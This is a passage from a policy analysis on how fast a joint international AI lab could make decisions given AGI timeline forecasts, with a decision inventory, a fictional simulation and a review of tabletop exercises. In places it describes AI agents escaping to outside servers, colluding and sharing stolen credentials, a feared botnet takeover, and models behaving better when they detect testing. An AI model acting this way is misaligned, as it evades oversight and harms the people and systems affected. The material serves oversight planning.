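| Compute purchase | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Run approval | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 38 |

The last row overstates how busy the lab would be. Its first chips would take nine months to arrive, so before mid-2028 it could approve only runs on someone else's chips. A full cycle also includes the run itself, because the board learns whether it was right only when the run ends. If a three-month run follows each six-week approval, a full cycle takes four and a half months, and the lab could complete 0, 1, 6 and 12 cycles by the four dates.

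Twelve months is optimistic by the standard of Intelsat or CERN. The next table counts council sessions for talks that open in January 2027.

| Founding time | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | October 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 12 months | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 24 months (Intelsat) | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 58 months (CERN) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every extra six months of negotiation leaves the council with one fewer session before the milestone. A better charter may justify losing a session if the milestone is five years away, but if it is 18 months away, the lost session can be the only one the council would have had.

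### Why one cycle corrects nothing

Suppose the council holds its first session in June 2028 and adopts a safety framework that requires too few reviews. Engineers discover the problem in September, when a model develops a dangerous ability between two reviews. The council can tighten the framework in December, five months after the milestone in July. It can correct a mistake one session after making it, but can't find out whether the correction worked until the session after that. Five sessions before mid-2030 therefore allow at most four corrections, and two yearly budgets allow one.

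If a flaw in the voting rules takes eight months to appear, the council cannot correct it at the next session and has to wait for the one after, so five sessions allow two corrections. A treaty amendment that took 37 months, as CERN's did, would not be in force by mid-2030 even if the members proposed it on the day the lab opened.

A technical board that meets every few weeks learns much faster. If mistakes would be reversible, that is a reason to let it decide questions that nobody can yet answer, such as how often to test a model during training.

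### Which milestone, and when

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

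In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simple method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's best guesses are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these guesses, uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19. This takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

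Small changes in these guesses move the date a long way. METR, the outside evaluator, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 but thinks its study underestimated the true figure. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029. The group's reading of Anthropic's staff surveys gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which moves the date to November 2027. A lab that opened in January 2028 would hold two council sessions before the latest of the three dates and none before the other two.

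By November the group was forecasting a harder milestone for an earlier date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They changed their forecast mainly because METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November at less than 4%.

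Other forecasters ask about different milestones. In July 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting website, listed median dates for two relevant questions on AGI. The question with the later date also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of prediction. The institute's medians apply only if such AI arrives before 2100.

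| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Council sessions for a lab opened in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 0 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | 1 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | 9 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than top professionals | 2047 | About 39 |
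| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than top professionals | 2050 | About 45 |

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its own target of an AI researcher by March 2028, two months after the imaginary lab opens.

The gap between 0 and 45 sessions exists partly because forecasters disagree about speed and partly because they define the milestone differently. AI could take over most AI research long before it outperformed every kind of professional, so the drafters should match the milestone to the decision. For rules on letting models do research inside the lab, the relevant date is when the automated researcher arrives, so those rules have to work from opening day. The later dates are a better guide for a clause like Forethought's, which reopens the treaty when AI can do almost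 any job.

### How far models move between sessions

METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It calls this length the model's "time horizon". On the original version of the test, time horizons doubled about every four months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between half-yearly council sessions, and by a factor of 2³, or 8, in a year. The table compares this with a rate half as fast.

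| Time between decisions | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Run approval, 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| Council session, 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Compute purchase, 9 months | 4.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Budget, 12 months | 8 times | 2.8 times |

Suppose the council writes its rules for supervising AI staff when models can do a task that would take a person one working day. By the next session, models can do tasks that would take nearly three days, and a year after the rules were written, eight days. If the rules require someone to check every finished task, that person must now review eight days of work at a time. The council could avoid some of this by making the rule depend on the length of the task, but it would then have to trust a measurement that several researchers have questioned.

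*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If it is between 3.6 and 4.4 months, time horizons grow 2.6 to 3.2 times between council sessions. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, an error that large would move the date when models reach a given horizon by almost five months, most of the time between two sessions. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also change the doubling time.

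In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) related the time tasks take humans to their difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This casts doubt on trends that begin with the early models, but it matters less for recent models because the relationship is close to regular above half an hour.

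The larger dispute is whether success on benchmarks carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the tasks models can reliably finish there are much shorter than the benchmark trend suggests. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could finish inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer can mark them.

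METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review account of the update. It reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

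It is easy to check whether a model has broken into a computer, so hacking ability probably follows the fast trend, and a joint lab should assume this when it makes security decisions. Choosing a research direction takes judgement, so AI may take over research more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. The drafters could therefore plan the lab's safeguards on the assumption that hacking ability doubles every four months and still doubt that an automated researcher will arrive in 2027.

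The evidence for that early date also has weaknesses. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. That estimate also rests on benchmark scores. Employees who used the best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive, but METR collected those answers in interviews and informal polls. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

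The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is hard to see in public models alone but becomes clear when unreleased ones are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) A government that follows only public releases would therefore notice a change of pace late. Members of a joint lab would see the lab's own unreleased models, but not a competitor's.

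### Taking the pace as given

The cycle count assumes the lab cannot influence the milestone's date, which is realistic for a lab with competitors, such as the proposed European one.

Governments also have a poor record of keeping up. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "mismatch in timescale" between AI and legislation. Congress can take several years to act, he writes, and in that time AI can go from a toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He says that safety advocates have therefore concentrated on measures that make it possible to react quickly later, such as laws that require companies to disclose more.

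On this view, the founders have to settle every slow decision before the lab opens. If a class has zero cycles in the table, the lab will reach the milestone with whatever terms the founders signed. In the mid-2028 case, those terms include the voting shares, the ownership of the models and the first year's budget. But each added question lengthens the talks, and six extra months mean one fewer session. Forethought also wants the founders to avoid locking in major decisions wherever possible, because their successors will know more.

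The founders can reduce this conflict by settling who decides and what happens by default, while leaving the answer open. They cannot know in 2027 how much of the lab's computing time AI safety research will need in 2029, but they can agree that it gets at least a fifth unless the council votes otherwise, and that the technical board may raise the share at any time. This rule would work even if the council never held a second session.

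### Whether anyone can choose the pace

Forethought argues that a project with a monopoly on AGI would have room to slow down while AI was improving quickly, and that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. To get decisively ahead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the ability to stop and start is well worth it.

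The size of this trade depends on how fast effective compute grows. At 15-fold a year, a tenfold larger run brings the milestone forward by ln 10 ÷ ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about ten months, and a threefold larger run by about five. For a lab that opened in January 2028, a milestone in mid-2030 would move to about September 2029, and the council would have three sessions instead of five. The project would then have to pause for ten months to recover the lost time. In return, it could choose when to pause, and a pause with a dangerous model available to study is probably more useful than the same months two years earlier. If the project's monopoly turned out to be incomplete, a ten-month lead would also let it pause for about that long before an outsider caught up.

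A pause lengthens the time before the milestone, so it adds directly to the count:

decision cycles = (months to the milestone + months of pause − months to found the lab) ÷ months in one cycle

Rival companies might achieve a similar effect by agreeing to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that they should, because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer by helping to build its successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

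Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law makes that difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training, and that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He thinks researchers could now use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. The extra time would give a joint lab two to four more council sessions and one or two more budgets.

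The pauses of 2026 were much shorter. OpenAI paused twice, for fourteen and eleven days. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, reports that he said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its security work was not ready. The longest of these pauses is as long as one run approval in the table and would not by itself give a council another session.

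Other companies did not wait. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but had released GPT-6.2 Astra by December. Amodei called his six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, if American companies slowed down together, they could use up their whole lead over China and give a joint lab time for only one or two more council sessions. A two-year pause would need China's agreement or a larger lead than he believes exists. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi says he believes the lead is larger and considers the objection about China weaker than Amodei does.

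A legal speed limit might last longer than a voluntary one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legal limit as one of five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its new frontier models, with an exception for safety research. If a lab trained three generations before the milestone and could not overlap the waits with other work, the legal wait would add six to nine months, enough time for one council session, while the 14-day wait would add six weeks.

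Agreeing on a limit also requires a way to measure speed. OpenAI has suggested using the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training and falls as models improve. As with METR's tests, there are doubts about whether such a measure tracks dangerous abilities.

Rival companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking competition law, and *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) gives them advice on limiting that risk. According to Zvi's *AI #188*, the White House accord of September gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards. A treaty that made one lab responsible for frontier training would probably avoid the problem, because governments would set the limits.

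Critics disagree about who should set the pace of AI development and how slow it should be. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation shapes what companies find profitable. But he does not want the industry to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow. When Anthropic called in June for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he doubted the call was genuine. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

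Many people besides Amodei support a slowdown. The think tank IFP cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draft guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. Lifland and colleagues, whose timelines are among the shortest, call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their forecast of 2027 assumes that nobody slows down on purpose, so it is compatible with their belief that people can change that date.

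A joint lab's monopoly begins only when it opens and its members stop training frontier models elsewhere, so companies and national governments control the pace of AI development during the negotiations. If an automated researcher arrives in 2027, a lab that opens in January 2028 is too late to delay it. Governments that want a joint lab to control the pace would therefore have to agree on a temporary limit first and negotiate the charter while that limit is in force. If they cannot agree on one, it is safer to plan for the date expected without a pause, because a charter written for one council session still works if there turn out to be five, provided the members can amend it.

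### Buying shares instead of founding a lab

Another response to short timelines is to avoid founding a new lab. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that governments, funds and ordinary people around the world buy shares in companies already developing AI, while the host government regulates them. Because the companies and share markets exist, the founding time in the formula falls almost to zero. From January 2027 to mid-2028, investors would have 18 months, enough for one annual shareholders' meeting and perhaps several quarterly reports, compared with six months for the joint lab. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made this option more practical.

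Shares give governments much less control than council seats do. A foreign pension fund with 2% of a company could vote against its directors but could not stop a training run, and the founders may hold shares with extra votes. The host government would keep its power to regulate, so a risky step would need both its agreement and the company's, but other countries would have no veto. Shareholders also profit from a faster release, so they are unlikely to push for a pause. And the plan would further enrich the founders and early investors, which some critics consider unfair to everyone who bears the risk.

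A government that expects the milestone within two years may still find shares worth buying, since they bring some income and influence before a treaty could. It can buy them and still negotiate a joint lab. Forethought's plan is partly an investment scheme, and existing shares could give a government leverage when the project chooses a company to build its models. The danger is that governments with valuable shares would lose interest in a lab that might reduce the shares' value.

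## Assembling the inventory and testing it on a simulated half-year

The table below lists the 22 decisions from the original list, with their original numbers, and adds separate rows for dealing with an unpaid contribution and suspending a member government's access. It runs roughly from the slowest decisions to the fastest. The required response times come from the four-step procedure, and the choice of who decides comes mostly from sorting by urgency and gravity. Both assume a lab that competes with private companies and trains a new generation of models about once a year. "Board" means the technical board, and "delegates" means the governments' on-call representatives.

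| Decision | Clock starts when | Required response time | Default | Who decides | Who gets notice | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the treaty (9) | A clause stops working | 1–3 years | Old clause binds everyone | Governments, by ratifying | Parliaments, public | Governments, by another amendment |
| Revise the safety framework (18) | A new generation of models is due | A year | Old framework applies | Council, on the board's advice | Staff, public | Council |
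| Replace the director-general (4) | Term nears its end, or post falls vacant | A year, or days for a stand-in | Named deputy takes over | Council | Staff, members | Council |
| Admit a member (1) | A country applies | 6–12 months | It stays outside | Council | Members, applicant | Council, by expulsion |
| Move the compute limit (15) | Limit stops tracking danger | 6–12 months | Old limit binds | Board up to tenfold a year, council beyond | Companies in member countries | Council |
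| Publish a model's weights (13) | The team applies | 6 months or more | Weights stay private | Board, then council | Members and outside testers, before the vote | Nobody |
| Choose the development company (7) | Bids close | 6 months | Nobody builds the models | Council | Bidders | Council, at break dates |
| Rewrite part of the model spec (6) | A rule produces bad behaviour | 4–7 months | Old text applies | Council for limits, board for details | Staff, users | Whoever decided |
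| Set the budget (11) | Lab submits its request on 1 June | 4 months | Last year's sum continues | Council | Finance ministries | Council, a year later |
| Deal with an unpaid contribution | Due date passes | 4 months | Reserve covers the gap | Council | All members | Council |
| Declare an outside country in breach (14) | A forbidden run begins | 90 days | It keeps its benefits | Delegates, then council | The accused country | Council |
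| License an invention (20) | A company applies | 3 months | Lab keeps it | Executive, or council for models | Members | Nobody until the licence ends |
| Open a model to outside users (12) | The team applies | 2 months | Model stays in the lab | Board | Members | Executive, within hours |
| Order chips (2) | Supplier makes an offer | 45–60 days | Offer lapses | Executive within its limits, otherwise council | Finance committee | Nobody, except by paying to cancel |
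| Divide computing time (17) | A new quarter approaches | A month | Last quarter's shares continue | Executive, or council for shares between countries | Research teams | Whoever decided |
| Approve a training run (3) | The team applies | 4 weeks | No run | Board, then governments may refuse | Members | Executive, by pausing it |
| Let staff use a new model (10) | The team applies | 2–4 weeks | Staff keep the older model | Board | Members | Executive, at once |
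| Suspend a member government's access | A serious breach | Days | Access continues | Executive | All other members | Council, within 30 days |
| Block a trick for getting round safeguards (19) | Somebody first uses it | 5 days | Misuse continues | Executive | Board | Executive |
| Abandon a run after a test (8) | Model passes a danger level | 1 day | Run pauses | Duty officer pauses, board abandons | Members | Board, from a saved copy |
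| Warn governments of a break-in (16) | Any employee has grounds for suspicion | 24 hours | Draft goes out unreviewed | Duty desk | Every member at once | Nobody, but a correction can follow |
| Withdraw a model (21) | Dangerous use begins | Hours | Dangerous use continues | Executive | Customers, members | Delegates, within 3 days |
| Suspend an employee's access (5) | Copying begins | Minutes to 24 hours | Alarm suspends access | Executive | Security team | Executive |
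| Cut off a running model (22) | Model leaves its instructions | Minutes | Monitor freezes it | Duty officer | Board, members | Board, within a day |

Declaring that an outside country has broken the rules can be urgent, even though it is a diplomatic decision. If the breach is a forbidden training run that takes 90 days, the model may exist before a half-yearly council meets, so the delegates need the power to suspend the country's benefits before then. Choosing the development company is slow, and the choice is very hard to undo halfway through a run, so the contract should contain break dates between generations of models. Decisions on licences and computing shares can wait because existing arrangements continue if a deadline is missed.

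Each entry in the notice column must give whoever can reverse the decision enough time to do so. If the council can overturn a suspension within 30 days but the executive reports it on day 28, the council has only two days left to act. When nobody can reverse a decision, the notice has to come before the vote.

### Twenty-six invented weeks

The simulation covers Monday 1 January to Sunday 1 July 2029, in the lab's second year. The council meets once in that time, on 13 June. The events and achieved times are fictional.

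| Date | Event | Required | Achieved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | A supplier offers chips for 45 days | 45 days | 156 days | Missed |
| 5 February | A team applies to start a run on chips that come free on 5 March | 28 days | 35 days | Missed |
| 12 February | A rival releases a stronger model, and the executive asks to open the lab's own | 60 days | 35 days | Met |
| 1 March | A member fails to pay €400 million | 121 days | 104 days | Met |
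| 4 May | A test puts a model in training above the danger level | 1 day | 5–19 days | Missed |
| 26 May | An agent reaches an outside server on a Saturday night: cut it off | 25 minutes | 20 minutes | Met |
| 26 May | The same incident: warn governments | 24 hours | 55 hours | Missed |

The chip offer was worth €600 million, half of it payable in 2030. The executive may sign only for purchases that the approved budget covers in full, so the offer had to wait for the council, and it lapsed on 22 February. Everybody followed the rules, so the lab would have to change them to accept such an offer in time. The delegates could vote on such offers remotely, or the council could set a ceiling each December on what the executive may commit for the following year.

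The training run started late because the team forgot that governments have ten days to refuse a run after the board votes. The board took 25 days and voted three days before the chips came free. No government refused, and the run began on 12 March, after the cluster had stood idle for a week at a cost of up to €42 million. The team should have applied at least a week earlier.

The strongest demand for speed came after the rival's release, when the director-general wanted the board to release the lab's own finished model within a week. The 60-day deadline is an estimate of when large customers would sign yearly contracts with the rival. Testers took 20 working days and the board five more, so the lab released the model on 19 March, 25 days before the deadline. The one urgent task the rival's release created was telling member governments what attackers could now do with the rival's model,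 and the inventory has no row for it.

The unpaid contribution could wait for the council because the reserve covered the gap until 30 June.

The lab also mishandled the worrying test result, though less obviously. On 20 April, a routine test found that the model's hacking ability had passed the level at which the team must report it, and the board put the matter on its agenda for 9 May. On 4 May, the next test put the model above the level at which a run must stop. The tester added the result to the existing file without raising an alarm, so the run continued until the board opened the file on 9 May. The model had passed the stopping level at some point between the two tests, so the lab took between 5 and 19 days to respond. Even if the tester had raised an alarm, testing every two weeks could not have ensured that the lab met a one-day deadline. Once a model passes the reporting level,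 the lab should test it daily.

At 02:10 on 26 May, a monitor froze the agent within a minute. By 02:30 the duty officer had frozen four others that it had messaged. The 25-minute limit is roughly how long the agents took to share stolen credentials in the Hugging Face break-in. The duty officer and an engineer then each assumed that the other would draft the warning to governments, and the desk did not send it until 09:30 on Monday.

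Pausing the run and sending the warning are meant to happen even if nobody decides, but in the simulation both depended on a person first filing a report. The testing system should raise the alarm itself, and every automatic freeze should create a draft warning for the desk.

### Signs of a bad classification

A lab can also find misclassified decisions in its own records, where the easiest sign to see is a queue. Suppose 30 matters have reached the council by 13 June and it can clear 12 in a session, so the other 18 wait until December. If matters have arrived evenly since the previous December session and the council takes them in order, the contribution missed on 1 March is about thirteenth in line, and the reserve will run out long before the council reaches it. If 30 new matters arrive every half-year, 54 will be waiting after three sessions. The council should take matters in order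 of deadline and let minor ones pass unless a member objects within three weeks. Any type of decision it always approves unchanged probably belongs with the board.

Staff who face a queue will soon label everything urgent. Suppose the board gets 50 requests a week, five of which need an answer the same day, and it can answer ten that quickly. If staff label requests honestly, it reaches all five. If they mark 40 as urgent and the board cannot tell them apart, it reaches one or two of the five on average. Staff should therefore have to write down what will happen, and on what date, if nobody decides. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an internal audit team to check that staff follow the safety protocols, and that team could also check a sample of these predictions against what happened. Requests to stop something should be exempt from this check, since staff who expect an audit may hesitate to raise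 an alarm.

Teams can avoid review by splitting training runs as well as purchases. If the board reviews runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a team can train a model, save the weights, and continue from the saved copy twice more, using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each time. The model has then used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP without an application to the board. Counting all the computation that has gone into a set of weights would prevent this. Auditors should also look for decisions bunched just below a threshold. If the threshold is €100 million and nine of 20 chip orders fall between €90 million and €100 million, somebody is probably sizing orders to avoid review.

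A lab that keeps renewing a provisional act is probably letting the wrong body make a lasting decision. The charter could allow one renewal, by a different body and on new evidence, and then require a vote. If a renewal request repeats last month's word for word, probably nobody has reconsidered the matter. The audit team could occasionally plant an obvious error in a renewal file to check whether anyone reads it.

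The decision about the run that passed a danger level in May changed class while people were handling it. Each row should therefore name the observation that moves a matter to a faster row, and the move should take effect without a meeting. Matters can also move to a slower row. For example, after the pause, the duty officer no longer decides whether to delete the model.

Some errors will be visible only to the people doing the work. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a channel for dissent and points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical disagreements raised by employees. The panelists ideally come from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can stay anonymous by sending a representative. A joint lab could use such a panel for complaints that a decision is in the wrong class, though the panel would be too slow during an emergency.

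The inventory also needs rules for revising it. The lab should re-estimate a row after every missed deadline and the whole table for every new generation of models. The technical board could decide by simple majority to make a stop faster or easier. Allowing more time for a stop, or taking a vote away from governments, should require the council's approval. If nobody has re-estimated the deadline for a stop within a year, the lab should halve it until somebody does.

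### What exercises with officials have found

Researchers have rehearsed AI emergencies with real officials, usually in tabletop exercises, where a facilitator describes a crisis and the players talk through their response. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. Without agreed triggers, the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They needed help from other countries, but negotiations were too slow during the crisis. Much of the discussion concerned the state's own stake in the developer, because acting against the company meant admitting a failure.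 Every member of a joint lab would be in that position, which is another reason to let a duty officer stop a model without asking ministers.

The American exercises involved fewer officials. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, ran a two-hour game four times for the research organisation RAND. The 50 players took the roles of the president's senior security advisers, but only 17 were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts. They first learned of a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and, a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

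The players' preferred response depended on who they thought was behind the attack. They wanted to make military preparations if it was China and to cooperate quickly with China if it was a rogue AI, and they could not do both. They therefore looked for steps that would be right in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. A joint lab's emergency rules could do the same, since freezing an agent makes sense before anyone knows why it misbehaved. All four groups also wanted a private channel to Beijing and ready-made plans for diplomacy, which they thought would be hard to set up in time.

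Players with the same facts could also disagree about how much time they had. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that, in six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI, the players' advice depended on this judgement, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive steps that would bypass normal government procedure. Members of a joint lab who disagreed in this way would put the same decision in different classes, so they should agree in advance on what starts each clock.

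Noticing the problem was a weak point in other exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises on the accidental release of an AI-designed virus, played by 119 officials, analysts and experts. The players' top priority was better surveillance and early warning. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games about a Chinese influence campaign, in which players struggled to work out who was responsible and decide on a response in time for it to be useful.

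Governments and companies also hold exercises but disclose less. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that more than 50 experts from companies and several governments took part in a four-hour exercise led by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. CISA did not reveal the scenario. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise and a plan to turn the lessons into a playbook. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* reports an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that the company also runs preparedness exercises, but it includes no findings.

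### What a simulation cannot show

The simulated half-year contains only events that somebody thought of, so four missed deadlines out of seven is not a forecast. The achieved response times are also guesses, and a real duty officer might take an hour to answer the phone. Running more simulations would not add the events that nobody thought of. For example, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games, but each of them used one of five prepared scenarios.

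A tabletop exercise does not measure actual response times either, because the facilitator controls the clock. When Smith and colleagues moved their game forward a week, the players did not spend a week making decisions. For decisions due within hours, the lab needs unannounced drills with real phone calls at night. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, a trade-press article that quotes consultants, recommends choosing measures such as response time beforehand and adding obstacles, for example a chief information officer stuck in a lift. A joint lab could tell its duty officer not to answer and time how long the staff take to reach the second duty officer.

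There is little evidence that exercises improve real responses. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024), a review, found only three papers that assess the participants and six that evaluate the exercise itself. *AgentBnB* (2025) lists common faults of cybersecurity exercises, including scripts that remove the sense of urgency, players who have to take several roles, and lessons that nobody records. Because the paper presents a software alternative, it may overemphasize these faults, but a joint lab could easily record its lessons by updating a row of the inventory after each exercise.

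The political side is the hardest to rehearse. An official who plays a minister loses nothing by admitting that the government backed a dangerous model. A delegate may vote within an hour in a drill but wait two days for instructions when the vote is real. A model in a drill may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.
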